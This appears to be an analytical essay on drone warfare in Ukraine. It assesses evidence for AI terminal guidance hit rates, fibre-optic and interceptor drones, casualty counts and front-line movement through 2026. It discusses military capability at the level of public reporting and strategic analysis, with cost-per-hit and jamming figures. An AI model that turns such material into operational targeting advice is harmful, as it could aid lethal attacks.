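Terminal guidance only has to work for a short time. Russian forces often protect valuable equipment with small jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres, and a drone flying at 60 km/h crosses 300 metres in 18 seconds. If the pilot can lock onto the target from outside that radius, the software has to keep it in view and steer towards it for those 18 seconds. That is much easier than finding a target unaided, which helps to explain why a cheap module can do it. The signal also fades near the ground and lag matters most during this last stretch of flight, so the software deals with those problems too.

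Larger jammers cover much wider areas and may cut the link before the pilot has found a target to lock onto. VGI-9, a Ukrainian system, can partly get around this by holding the drone's height, speed and direction through the jammed area, so the pilot can look for a target on the far side. Guidance software cannot prevent failures caused by dead batteries, faulty warheads or soldiers who shoot drones down with shotguns.

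Jajcay's figures suggest how much onboard AI could help. If the software had saved every drone that his team lost to jamming and interference, the hit rate would have risen from 43 percent to 80 percent. If it had saved half of them, the rate would have been about 62 percent. Either would be a large improvement, though less than double the original rate. The true figure would depend on how near the drones were to their targets when the link broke, which Jajcay doesn't report.

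### The best-known estimate

Kateryna Bondar reported a much larger gain in a March 2025 study for CSIS. Bondar put the success rate at around 10 to 20 percent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 percent with it, and wrote that one or two drones could often do a job that used to take eight or nine. Bondar interviewed dozens of people in the Ukrainian forces and the defence industry, and several from different organisations agreed that the percentages were right. Their agreement is better evidence than one company's word, but people who work together may all be repeating the same number, so it is weaker evidence than a count would be.

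According to the study's summary, autonomous navigation makes success three to four times more likely. The percentages imply that it makes success 3.5 to 8 times more likely, or about five times using the midpoint of each range.

Much of the gain comes from the low success rate without AI. Bondar's interviewees also told her that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time without it. *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, a February 2025 paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, reported that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPVs failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the pilot's skill.

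| Ordinary FPV drones | What the figure covers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, most missions | Small, low-cost FPVs | 10–15% |
| CSIS, highly skilled pilots | The same kind of mission | 30–50% |
| RUSI | Drones that reach their target | 20–40% |
| Jajcay, missions flown | Hits on the intended target that explode | 43% |
| Jajcay, missions requested | The same, including missions his team declined | 20–30% |

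A 75 percent hit rate would be five times that of an ordinary crew in the CSIS study but less than twice that of Jajcay's team. If both comparisons are right, terminal guidance helps weak crews far more than strong ones and narrows the gap between them. The training times also support this, since soldiers can learn the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day.

RUSI found that most FPVs that struck armoured vehicles failed to destroy them. Terminal guidance may slightly lower the odds of a kill, because it aims at the vehicle as a whole, while a good pilot with a working link can pick a weak spot. VGI-9 lets the pilot make small corrections, but only while the link lasts.

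### How many drones it takes

If each drone has a 15 percent chance of hitting, a crew needs an average of 6.7 drones for each hit. At 75 percent, it needs 1.3. The difference is larger for a crew that needs a 90 percent chance of at least one hit, which would take 15 drones at the lower rate and two at the higher one.

The software can only help drones that survive until it takes over. If 30 of every 100 drones crash, run out of power or fall to enemy fire before then, the hit rate can't exceed 70 percent, however good the software is. If the software then steers 90 percent of the remaining drones into the target and 90 percent of those warheads explode, the overall rate is 57 percent, or about 1.8 drones per hit. If all three figures were 90 percent, the overall rate would be 73 percent.

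The CSIS figure is therefore easier to believe as the share of drones that hit after locking on than as the share of all drones launched. Bondar calls it a "target engagement success rate", which could mean either.

The software can be worth buying even if the higher figure is wrong. Jajcay put the cost of an FPV sortie at about $500, and The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a guidance module for $50 to $100. At $100, the module adds a fifth to the cost of a sortie, so it pays for itself once it raises the hit rate by a fifth, for example from 15 to 18 percent. At a 15 percent hit rate without the module, each hit costs about $3,300. With the module, a hit costs about $2,000 if the rate doubles and $800 if it reaches 75 percent.

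But some hits add little. Jajcay found that the large majority of his team's sorties went against targets that another weapon had already hit, usually a mortar, whose shells cost less than $100 each, or a bomb-dropping drone. Only a single-digit percentage of missions ended in a successful precision strike that no other weapon could have made. If commanders sent AI-guided drones on the same kinds of missions, much of the improvement in the hit rate would be wasted.

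### Other reasons a hit rate might rise

AI drones may go to better crews. Suppose that skilled pilots hit 45 percent of the time and beginners 15 percent, and that the software adds ten points for anyone who uses it. If only the skilled pilots get it, AI drones will hit 55 percent of the time and ordinary drones 15 percent. The software will seem to have almost quadrupled the hit rate, though it raised the skilled pilots' rate by less than a quarter.

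Beginners may instead get most of the AI drones, since manufacturers promote terminal guidance as a way for beginners to perform like experts. A simple comparison of hit rates would then understate how much the software helps. Without knowing who flew the drones, an outsider can't tell whether the comparison overstates or understates the software's effect.

Target choice also affects the hit rate. According to CSIS, VGI-9 works best against large, valuable targets such as tanks and artillery. A tank in a field is much easier to hit than a soldier in a trench, with or without AI, so if crews save their guided drones for tanks, the hit rate will look good partly for that reason. The looser "reasonable radius" standard for a hit may also inflate the CSIS figures.

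Ordinary radio drones have improved too. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army Research Centre based on interviews with 38 people, describes a move to digital video links that hop between frequencies and to a much wider range of frequencies. Neither army had enough jammers to cover the whole range. A unit that adopted terminal guidance and new radios in the same year might credit the software with gains that came from the radios.

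Finally, the companies that report results also sell the modules. By March 2025, two of them had told CSIS that their systems could hit vehicles moving at 64 and 80 km/h. But Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that AI drones couldn't yet hit moving trucks. Both could be accurate if the companies were describing their best systems in good conditions and the article was describing what most crews had at the front.

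### Evidence from 2026

That limit was gone by the spring of 2026. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, describes guided drones relentlessly striking Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles from the front. He argues that Jajcay was right about jamming at the time but that AI has since largely solved the problem, first in FPVs from 2025 and then in longer-range drones. Sceptical assessments such as ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) predate most of these developments.

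The best-documented of the new weapons is the Hornet, a fixed-wing attack drone with a range of more than 200 kilometres, made by Perennial Autonomy, a company Eric Schmidt founded. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of their strikes relied on AI guidance. This shows that the Hornet works well enough for Ukraine to use it in large numbers, but not how many of the 10,000 hit anything.

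A Russian Telegram channel that analyses captured Ukrainian drones put the Hornet's success rate above 80 percent, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. A Russian analyst has no obvious reason to flatter a Ukrainian weapon, so the figure deserves some weight. But Russians are more likely to notice drones that reach a road full of trucks than drones that come down in a field 50 kilometres away, which would push the estimate up. Russian military engineers had also been impressed by the Bumblebee, an earlier drone from the same company, and Ruzic cites a Russian intelligence report that praised the quality of its parts and predicted that the technology would prove effective. By the spring of 2025, the Bumblebee had made more than 1,000 combat flights.

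Official Ukrainian figures are mostly about scale. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*, from August 2026, reports that the armed forces use more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision to strike targets and that more than 200 companies make AI-equipped drones. It gives no hit rate. Its 70 percent figure is the share of enemy equipment that one of the ministry's recognition systems detects in video from the front. The 30 percent it misses also matters because a drone can't lock onto a target that neither the software nor the pilot has detected.

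Soldiers say the software helps them find and hit targets they might otherwise miss. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* reports that a pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters about hitting what looked like a Russian tank some 20 kilometres away, which he thought impossible without AI guidance. In *Знайшов* ("Found"), Martyshchenko quotes a soldier who said that the AI detects a target from a kilometre away and marks it with a square even when the pilot may not see it. These accounts are good evidence that some hits wouldn't have happened without the software. They can't show how often that is true, because pilots rarely give interviews about the drones they lose.

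Some important strikes still depend on people. Ukraine's Lyutyi drone reportedly accounted for up to 80 percent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries by early 2025, and a person steered it for most of the final approach. In September 2026, a Russian security source told the state news agency Tass that most Ukrainian drones striking Russia follow preprogrammed routes, but some of those sent against the most valuable targets remain under active control, according to Rozouvan.

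### Russia's Lancet

The most widely repeated hit rate for any drone in the war is for the Lancet, a Russian attack drone that circles an area until its crew finds a target. Ruzic writes that Russia claimed a rate of 77.7 percent by mid-2024, but the number comes from LostArmour, a website that Shephard Media's *Russia reaches new monthly record for Lancet use in Ukraine* describes as pro-Russian.

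LostArmour recorded 2,806 uses of the Lancet, according to www1.ru's *Lancet kamikaze drones successfully hit targets in 77% of cases* (2025). It counted 738 targets as destroyed and 1,444 as damaged, or 2,182 hits. Another 417 uses had no footage to confirm the result. The remaining 207, about 7 percent of the total, were presumably known misses.

Such a low miss rate would be extraordinary for any weapon, and the way the website collects its data is a simpler explanation for it. The website tracks strikes that have become public, mostly through video, and Russian units have much more reason to publish hits than misses. Army Recognition called the recorded uses "launches", which makes the figure look like a hit rate for every Lancet fired. If the Russians had launched twice as many Lancets with the same number of hits, the rate would be 39 percent.

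Some of the hits are doubtful as well. Forbes' *Spiking The Guns* (2024) cites a RUSI report on cases in which Lancets struck artillery without damaging it. One Ukrainian officer had seen his own gun reported destroyed online several times while it still worked. ZALA, the Lancet's maker, counts more than 1,070 towed howitzers as destroyed, also based on open sources.

By contrast, Ukraine's General Staff counted 7,947 Lancet and Molniya drones in the week from 29 October to 4 November 2026 and reported stopping 7,225 of them, almost 91 percent, according to Ukrinform's *Сили оборони за тиждень знешкодили понад 90% російських «Ланцетів» і «Молній»* (2026). If that is accurate, at most 722, or 9 percent, could have hit anything.

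The Ukrainian count doesn't establish that the Lancet's real hit rate is below 10 percent, because it combines the Lancet with the Molniya, a simpler fixed-wing drone, and doesn't give the number of each. If 400 of the 7,947 were Lancets, every one could have got through and the total would be the same. The count is also two years more recent than most of LostArmour's data, and it comes from the army that shot the drones down. Neither figure is reliable enough to show how often a Lancet hits.

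Neither would reveal much about AI in any case. Some Lancets carry Nvidia chips for automatic targeting, but LostArmour's total doesn't separate their attacks from those a person steered to the end.

Better terminal guidance can't help drones that are lost to air defences before they reach the target. Ukrainian officers told RUSI researchers that when they send 100 to 150 long-range drones against a well-defended site in Russia, about 10 usually reach it, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Even with perfect terminal guidance, only 7 to 10 percent of the drones launched would hit. At $20,000 to $80,000 per drone, each one that arrives costs $200,000 to $1.2 million, including the drones lost on the way.

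### Fibre-optic drones

Armies can also beat jamming without any AI. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies. The cable carries the pilot's commands and the camera's picture, so there is no radio signal to jam. Molloy traces the first confirmed sighting to March 2024, when the Ukrainian radio expert Serhiy Beskrestnov identified Russian drones of this type. Ukrainians had copied them within a week. In January 2026 fibre-optic drones typically flew 15 to 25 kilometres, and more recent reports mention 40 to 50.

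Fibre-optic cable also solves the problem of lost signal near the ground, and does so better than software can. A pilot can fly a fibre-optic drone down a corridor or into a basement and watch the whole way. Crews also land these drones beside a road and wait for a vehicle to pass. Software that locks onto a visible target can't search this way.

A fibre-optic drone's reel of cable is heavy, so the drone carries less explosive and turns less sharply. The cable also catches on trees, and during the fighting in Russia's Kursk region this forced pilots to fly slowly enough for Ukrainian soldiers to shoot the drones down with shotguns. Jajcay reported that several pilots he knew refused to use fibre-optic drones, partly because they can't circle or double back without tangling the cable. He put the price of one with 10 kilometres of cable at about twice that of a radio drone, which would make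 it around $1,000. At that price, a fibre-optic drone has to hit two-thirds more often than an AI-guided one to match its cost per hit.

AI-guided drones are usually compared with ordinary radio drones, which the enemy can jam. This comparison gives AI too much credit, because an army without terminal guidance would have bought more fibre-optic drones, as far as the supply of cable allowed, and some of the hits now credited to AI would have happened anyway. StrategyPage's *Winning: Ukrainian Attack Drones Outclass Russian Models* (2026) puts the share of drones with fibre-optic control at 32 percent for Ukraine and 24 percent for Russia, without giving a source. If that is roughly right, by the spring of 2026 both armies were relying heavily on cable to avoid jamming.

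Comparing AI-guided drones with fibre-optic ones could also help show what AI contributes, because both overcome jamming but only the AI takes over from the pilot at the end of the flight. If the two hit equally often over open ground, AI is mainly a cheaper way around jamming. If beginners hit far more often with AI than with a cable, the software is also replacing pilot skill.

### Interceptor drones

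Interceptors are drones that destroy other drones. Ukraine developed them as a cheap way to stop Russia's Shaheds, and each costs $1,000 to $5,000, according to Molloy. A Ukrainian unit first destroyed a fixed-wing drone with an FPV in February 2024.

Interceptions are easier to count than hits on ground targets. Defenders track incoming drones, so they know roughly how many there were. They can also easily tell whether a Shahed has fallen, while a dug-in gun may look the same before and after a hit.

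The usual figure is the share of enemy drones that defenders stopped, not the interceptor's hit rate. Molloy gives an interception rate of 92 percent for Shaheds in May 2026, which includes those stopped by missiles, guns and jamming. Even if interceptor drones had stopped them all, each interceptor could have had a much lower hit rate. Sending three at every Shahed would stop 92 percent of them if each interceptor had a 57 percent chance of hitting.

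RBC-Ukraine's *Штучний інтелект допомагає знищувати "Шахеди"* (2026) reported in August that some interceptors carry systems that help the operator lock onto a Shahed and stay locked on. Others don't, so the success of interceptors in general isn't evidence that AI makes them hit more often. A useful hit rate for Perennial Autonomy's Merops interceptor would require the number launched as well as the number of Shaheds it brought down.

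There are good reasons to expect AI to help intercept Shahed drones. A Shahed's speed makes it hard for a pilot to catch by hand, but it usually flies in a straight line against an empty sky, so software can follow it fairly easily once it has a lock. Ukraine's defence ministry has also made interception the focus of a secure database that more than 100 companies use to train their models. Interception may be the first use of terminal guidance to achieve a reliable hit rate.

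### How many drones carry AI?

The only firm share is the half of one percent in 2024, which covers purchases rather than use. The Hornets come to about 3,300 a month, less than 2 percent of the roughly 200,000 drones Ukraine was using each month in 2025, but they are only one of the ministry's 70 or more systems.

Ukraine says that strikes using AI increased tenfold in 2026, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінює сучасну війну та прискорює роботу дронів* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. Without a starting figure, the current share of strikes using AI is unclear. If the total number of strikes stayed the same, a tenfold rise would bring the share from 0.5 percent to 5 percent, or from 5 percent to 50 percent. A strike "using AI" might also be one in which software found the target and a person flew the drone. The ministry says it aims to equip 100 percent of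 drones at the front with computer vision and AI, so it had not done this by August.

The share of drones with AI matters as much as their hit rate. If ordinary drones hit 15 percent of the time and AI-guided ones 75 percent, an army with AI on half a percent of its drones has an average hit rate of 15.3 percent, a difference nobody at the front would notice. With AI on a tenth of them the average is 21 percent, and with AI on half it is 45 percent. Even on the most generous estimate of its effect, AI could have made hardly any difference to Ukraine's overall hit rate in 2024.

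## Have drones changed the ground war in Ukraine, and how much of that is AI?

Drones now cause most of the casualties in Ukraine, and both armies have changed how they move, attack and bring up supplies because of them. It is harder to say whether drones decide who gains ground. Both sides used many more of them in 2025 and again in 2026, yet Russia advanced faster in 2025 and had almost stopped by the autumn of 2026. AI has probably mattered less so far than the number of drones. The strongest case that AI has affected the front is its use in strikes on supply roads far behind it.

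### Two million hits

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, claimed in September that drones account for more than 95 percent of strikes on the battlefield (Thomas, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, 2026). According to defence ministry totals, Ukrainian drones hit more than 2 million targets and killed or badly wounded more than 320,000 Russian soldiers between the start of the year and 19 November (Ukrinform, *Сили оборони цьогоріч уразили дронами понад 2 мільйони ворожих цілей*, 2026). October set a monthly record of over 257,000 hits, almost two and a half times January's total.

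Drones' share of strikes can differ from their share of casualties, since a mine that kills a soldier probably doesn't count as a strike, and a shell that hits nobody may still stop an attack. Estimates of their share of casualties are somewhat lower. *Ukraine's Drone War* (Kasapoğlu, 2026), a report for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites estimates that drones caused 70 to 80 percent of the killed and wounded on both sides in 2025. *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Zagorodnyuk, 2026) credits Ukraine's drone units with more than 80 percent of Russian casualties, though they make up 20 percent of the force.

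The ministry's count roughly fits these estimates. Ukraine's General Staff put total Russian losses at 449,404 for January to November 2026, including 68,104 in November. That implies about 420,000 losses by 19 November, and the ministry's 320,000 is about three-quarters of that. Both figures come from the Ukrainian military, so their agreement doesn't show that they are correct. EconoTimes' *Ukraine Estimates Record 68,104 Russian Personnel Losses in November* (2026) also notes that the General Staff doesn't separate the dead from the wounded.

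### How Ukraine counts a hit

Ukrainian units log each hit in Delta, the military's shared map, with video as evidence. Specialists at Brave1, the government's defence technology programme, then check the claim. A confirmed hit earns the unit points to spend on equipment in Brave1's online marketplace. Units earn points in the same way for successful ground robot missions, according to Farrell (2026), in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*.

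Video makes this count more reliable than most armies' estimates of enemy losses, but rewarding units for each hit can raise the total. Two crews may each film a strike on the same truck. Jajcay's team flew most of its sorties against targets that another weapon had already hit, and if such hits earn points, units have a reason to make more of them. Reporting may also have become more complete during the year, because units that used to neglect their paperwork now get drones for doing it.

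The count could also understate what AI-guided drones achieve. A drone with terminal guidance can lose its video link just before impact, so its crew may have no video of the hit to submit unless a second drone is filming.

Hits grew faster than Russian losses, which is a reason for some caution about the growth in the total. Hits in October were almost 2.5 times January's, while Russian losses in October, by the General Staff's figures, were only about 1.5 times the average of the previous nine months, roughly 36,300 a month. The comparison is rough because it sets one month against an average. Still, much of the increase in hits must have come from vehicles, shelters, equipment and other targets, or from fuller counting. Only about one in six of the year's 2 million targets was a soldier.

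### Life in the kill zone

Soldiers call the strip on both sides of the front line the "kill zone" because drones can detect and strike almost anything that moves there in the open. Kasapoğlu estimates that it extends about 10 kilometres on each side of the line. Farrell reports that Russian FPV drones have in effect stopped ordinary vehicles from carrying supplies, rotating troops or evacuating the wounded there, as those vehicles did earlier in the war.

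Both armies have spread out in response to drones. Russia sends groups of two to five soldiers to slip between Ukrainian positions, and follows with motorcycles, buggies and occasionally armour where they find a gap. Ukrainian positions are often 50 metres apart with two or three soldiers in each, or about 40 to 60 soldiers per kilometre on the forward line. Behind them, a company of 60 to 200 soldiers may occupy three kilometres of depth.

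These numbers are very low, but armies had been thinning their lines for two centuries before drones appeared. By Kasapoğlu's figures, Wellington had about 12,400 men per kilometre at Waterloo in 1815, and Germany about 2,200 on the Western Front in 1915. The Boers often held a front in South Africa with fewer than 500. Wellington's figure includes his reserves and the Ukrainian figure covers only the forward line, so the real drop is smaller than it looks. The trend supports Biddle's view that spreading out is an old answer to firepower. Drones seem to have made armies spread out much further, leaving defenders with gaps that a handful of men can walk through.

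Ground robots have taken over much of the supply work that trucks used to do. Ukraine's defence ministry counted 31,398 robot missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January. The great majority were deliveries, though robots also evacuate casualties, lay mines and attack. The General Staff claims the robots can cut casualties by up to 30 percent. In April 2026 Ukrainian forces reportedly took a Russian position using only flying and ground drones.

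The robot count reflects both how dangerous the roads have become and technical progress. An army whose trucks could still reach the front wouldn't need 31,000 robot trips a month. A delivery robot also doesn't need AI, since a person can steer it by remote control, as Ukrainian operators did with the robots in the all-robot attack near Lyptsi in 2024.

### Did the front move differently?

If drones were deciding the ground war, the front should have moved differently as their numbers rose. It did, but not in one direction.

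| Period | Russian net gain, square kilometres per day | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 9.9 | ISW |
| 2025 | 13.2 | ISW |
| October–December 2025 | 14.9 | ISW's monthly rates |
| January–March 2026 | About 6 | Calculated from ISW's figures |
| All of 2026 to 7 December | About 5 | Ukraine's army chief |
| September–November 2026 | −2.8 | Black Bird Group |
| November 2026 | 0.7 | ISW |

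The annual figures for 2024 and 2025 come from ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 31, 2025* (2025), and the monthly rates from UNN's *Russia accelerated its offensive in Ukraine in 2025*. Euromaidan Press' *Russian advance is slowing* gives ISW's average of 10.66 square kilometres a day for the six months to March 2026. If those months began in October, subtracting the October to December gains leaves about 6 square kilometres a day for the first quarter of 2026.

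Russia took 4,831 square kilometres of Ukraine in 2025, a third more than the 3,604 it took in 2024, even though Ukraine's drone production doubled over the same period, from about 2 million to 4 million. But Ukraine inflicted more casualties for each square kilometre Russia took. ISW calculated 78 Russian casualties per square kilometre in 2025, including land Russia retook in its own Kursk region, up from 53 in autumn 2024.

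Even Russia's faster advance was slow. A January 2026 CSIS study, summarised in UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Invasion of Ukraine Has Slowed to a Crawl*, estimated that Russia gained only 0.6 percent of Ukraine's territory in 2024 and 0.8 percent in 2025. It advanced about 15 metres a day towards the town of Chasiv Yar for nearly two years, slower than some notorious offensives of the First World War.

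The change in 2026 was much larger. *Russia took about 1,700 km² of Ukraine in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Ukraine's commander-in-chief put Russian gains at about 1,700 square kilometres by 7 December, while Russia claimed 6,500. The Ukrainian figure is about 5 square kilometres a day, more than 60 percent below the 2025 rate. The General Staff counted an average of 40,900 Russian losses a month in the first 11 months of 2026, up from 34,700 in 2025.

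By autumn the trackers no longer agreed on which side was advancing. DSnews.ua's *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій* (2026) reported that the Black Bird Group, a non-governmental organisation that maps the war, found that Russian-held territory shrank by 88 square kilometres in November and by 257 over three months. *Putin’s Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026) reported that ISW estimated a net Russian gain of just under 20 square kilometres in November. There was more fighting than that net figure suggests, since Russian troops had seized or consolidated nearly 197 square kilometres and lost ground elsewhere.

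Two careful trackers differ by about 100 square kilometres, which is more than the movement either recorded for the month. Drones are partly responsible, because small groups hiding in the same village leave no clear line to draw. The trackers also revise their maps. Russia Matters' *The Russia-Ukraine War Report Card, Nov. 26, 2025* (2025) says ISW showed a sudden Russian surge in late November 2025, which its staff attributed to redrawing the line to match Ukrainian reports, not to a new offensive. The peak monthly rate, 21 square kilometres a day in November 2025, is therefore too high, and the rate for some earlier month is too low.

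These errors are too small to explain a fall from 4,831 square kilometres to about 1,700. Jomini of the West (2026), in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, judged it 80 to 95 percent likely that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas had run its course. In the last week of November, Russia lost ground there for the sixth week in a row, and its attacks along the front fell from 179 a day to 147. But Ukraine gained nothing that week, Russia took 14 square kilometres north and north-east of Kharkiv, and freezing ground was starting to make it easier for vehicles to move.

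### What happened in the fog

Bad weather helps show how much Ukraine's defence depends on drones. At 4 a.m. on 13 November 2026, fog settled over Donetsk region and stayed for nine hours. Russian troops attacked under its cover towards Kramatorsk and Sloviansk, the last two large cities in the region that Ukraine still held. The fog halved Ukrainian drone sorties, according to Axe (2026) in *As Fog Settled On The East, Russia Attacked Three Ways*. Russia sent in armoured vehicles and also tried to infiltrate infantry on foot, with mixed results. Ukrainians still spotted one column of BMP-3 infantry fighting vehicles about 15 kilometres from the disputed zone, and it had no chance of success.

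Ukraine's drone forces, a separate branch of the military, reported hitting 688 Russian soldiers on 12 November and 437 on the day of the fog, a fall of 36 percent, according to *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* (Vivdych, 2026).

The fog lasted 38 percent of the day, so this is about what we would expect if the drones hit almost nobody during the fog and hit soldiers at their usual rate afterwards. The match may be a coincidence, because the drone forces fight along much of the front and not only in Donetsk. The comparison also covers only two days, and if 12 November was unusually good for the drone crews, part of the fall would have happened even in clear weather. But Russian troops were attacking on the 13th, and soldiers who leave their shelters are easier to hit, so the fog may have saved more of them than the count implies.

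Even the foggy day was busy by earlier standards. The same branch hit 8,473 soldiers in all of November 2025, or about 280 a day, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine says drones hit 23,441 Russian targets in November*.

The fighting for Pokrovsk in autumn 2025 supports the same conclusion. ISW's *Russian Partial Battlefield Air Interdiction Enabled Recent Russian Advances in Pokrovsk* reports a senior Ukrainian officer's estimate that 30 to 40 Russian soldiers could get into the city when rain or fog grounded the drones, but no more than 10 in fair weather. ISW concluded that the weather helped Russia but wasn't decisive. The mixed results of the fog attacks a year later seem to support that.

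Weather also complicates the comparison between the two years. In late November, Euromaidan Press' *Russian troops love fog* (2026) reported far less fog than usual that autumn. If fog lets Russian troops move and 2026 had little of it, clear weather partly explains why the front was static.

Fog grounds AI-guided and ordinary drones alike, because computer vision needs a picture of the target just as a human pilot does. Comparing foggy days with clear ones can therefore show a lot about the effect of drones but almost nothing about the effect of AI. Heavy jamming would be a better test of AI. If the number of hits did not fall on the days with the worst jamming, guidance software would be one likely reason, along with fibre-optic cable.

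### Drone numbers, links and maps

Several other things changed along with AI, and some of them could explain much of the record by themselves.

The most obvious explanation for the rise in hits is that Ukraine is using more drones. Axe (2026), in *Russia Is Losing In Ukraine. Three Numbers Explain Why*, puts its use at 25,000 a day, or about 750,000 a month, nearly four times the 200,000 a month of 2025. That increase could account for the whole rise. October's 257,000 hits would be about one for every three drones, which is in the range that ordinary FPVs already achieved. This check is rough, because the figures come from different months and some bomber drones fly many missions, but it doesn't suggest that AI had transformed the average drone by the end of 2026.

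Mines, fortifications and artillery still affect the ground war too. ISW thought the layout of Ukraine's fortified areas had slowed Russia in some places in 2025, according to Kyiv Post's *ISW Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 31, 2025* (2025). Ukraine built its "wall of drones" partly because it was short of soldiers and equipment. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 15, 2025* (2025) argues that the lack of artillery left Ukrainian troops with few alternatives when bad weather disrupted some of the drones. An army with plenty of shells might have got the same results with fewer drones, so the drones' very high share of casualties partly reflects Ukraine's shortages.

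Connectivity is the one factor that changed fairly cleanly for one side. In February 2026 Ukraine restricted Russia's use of Starlink, the satellite internet service, on long-range drones. Zagorodnyuk points out that this revealed Russian pilots had been steering drones live at distances that used to require strategic weapons. If onboard software had been finding the targets, losing the link would have mattered much less. The episode is therefore evidence that in early 2026 these drones depended mostly on human pilots and their connection to the drones.

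Russia's advance slowed from about 15 square kilometres a day in the last three months of 2025 to about 6 in the first three of 2026, but a tracker's monthly figures can't separate the restriction's effect from those of other changes at the time. The 2026 period includes January, before the restriction, and covers winter months. Zagorodnyuk gives no count of Russian strikes before and after the restriction.

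Delta, a battlefield network, is another possible explanation. Volunteers and military technologists began adapting the idea of networked warfare for Ukraine in 2014, and use of the system grew rapidly after 2022, once broadband reached even remote parts of the front. It combines reports from drones, satellites, microphones, intercepted signals and individual soldiers. Zagorodnyuk argues that much of drones' apparent precision comes from knowing where to send them. An FPV drone's battery lasts only a short time, and a pilot who already has a target's location doesn't waste it searching. The network can cut the time between seeing a target and striking it to minutes, sometimes seconds.

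NATO's Hedgehog exercise in Estonia in May 2025 demonstrated this. According to accounts that Kasapoğlu cites, a Ukrainian team of about 10, using Delta, notionally destroyed 17 armoured vehicles and made 30 more strikes in about half a day. The opposing force, several thousand soldiers including part of a British brigade, moved as though nobody could see it. Biddle expects any new weapon to do well against an enemy this careless. The Ukrainians also had frontline experience, good drones and AI analysis of the data, so the exercise shows how well these work together but not which matters most.

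Russia's shortage of soldiers may have slowed it as much as any Ukrainian technology. The economist Janis Kluge, whom Smart and Pfarrer cite, estimates that about 263,000 people joined the Russian army on contract between January and September 2026, almost a tenth fewer than in the same months of 2025. That is about 29,000 a month, while the General Staff estimated Russian losses at 68,104 for November alone. Even if the loss estimate is much too high and many of the wounded return, Russia was probably losing soldiers faster than it could replace them. Drones caused most of those losses, so the shortage is partly a result of drones, which could win ground slowly by leaving the enemy with too few trained soldiers to attack.

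### When both sides have the same tools

Drones helped Russia advance in 2025. ISW attributes Russia's faster progress to a new method that combined strikes on Ukrainian supply routes, infiltration and attacks by many small groups. RBC-Ukraine dates the drones' first successes against the supply routes to early spring. Russian crews also hunted Ukrainian drone operators. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 12, 2025* (2025) describes how this opened gaps in the defence that infantry could use, and attributes the gains around Pokrovsk and Hulyaipole mainly to Russian innovation. Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit that specialises in such work, grew from about 1,450 people in 2025 to roughly 5,000 by spring 2026.

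By the end of 2025, ISW thought Ukraine was starting its own campaign against Russian supply lines. During 2026, Ukraine developed what Zagorodnyuk calls mid-strike drones, which attack depots, command posts and roads 30 to 300 kilometres behind the front. The advantage passed from Russia to Ukraine within about a year, although the number of drones grew throughout.

A simple model that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester developed in 1916 helps to explain why. In it, one side's daily losses equal the number of enemy soldiers multiplied by the rate at which each of them puts opponents out of action. Suppose 3,000 attackers face 2,000 defenders and each soldier disables 0.01 enemies a day. The attackers lose 20 soldiers a day and the defenders 30. If both sides get a drone that doubles the rate, the attackers lose 40 a day and the defenders 60. Both sides lose soldiers twice as fast,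 but the loss-exchange ratio and the likely winner stay the same. If only the defenders have the drone, the attackers lose 40 a day and the defenders still lose 30, which almost cancels out the attackers' larger numbers.

In this model, a technology changes the result only while one side has more of it or uses it better. Kasapoğlu, drawing on the physicist Andrew Ilachinski, objects that the model treats effectiveness as fixed and leaves out terrain, concealment and adaptation. Concealment matters particularly here because attackers have to move and defenders can often stay hidden, so drones that can hit whatever moves are more useful to the defender. Zagorodnyuk thinks the technology favours defence for this reason, at least for now.

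Tools that both sides have would then still make attacking harder for everyone, leaving the front roughly where it was but with much higher losses. That is a fair description of late 2026, and it would count as a change in the character of the campaign even though neither side had gained a lasting edge.

The same copying is under way with AI. In 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence published details of the V2U, a Russian drone used around Sumy that appears to choose its own targets with an Nvidia chip on a Chinese minicomputer. Ukraine will probably keep any advantage from terminal guidance only until Russia fits something similar to enough of its own drones.

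### How much of it is AI?

Kasapoğlu makes the larger claim for AI, describing the war as a move towards "hyperwar", in which AI, sensors and autonomous weapons accelerate the cycle of observing, deciding and acting to machine speed. His evidence is strongest on data. Delta now includes AI analysis of live video, and Ukraine has an enormous stock of labelled battlefield images. Russian crews keep adding cages, improvised armour and camouflage to their vehicles, which makes older recognition models less accurate, so an army that can retrain on recent footage has an advantage. In early 2026 Ukraine decided to share this data with its partners to train their models.

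But Kasapoğlu also writes that AI has so far mostly provided limited assistance, such as navigation, target recognition and guidance in the last stretch of flight, with a person still flying or supervising in most cases. Zagorodnyuk believes a military revolution is under way, but he also warns that fully autonomous weapons are immature and that "much of the 'intelligence' behind drone warfare is still human". The revolution he describes consists of cheap precision, visibility and fast adaptation, and it would continue without AI. He expects AI to compound these changes, but mostly in the future.

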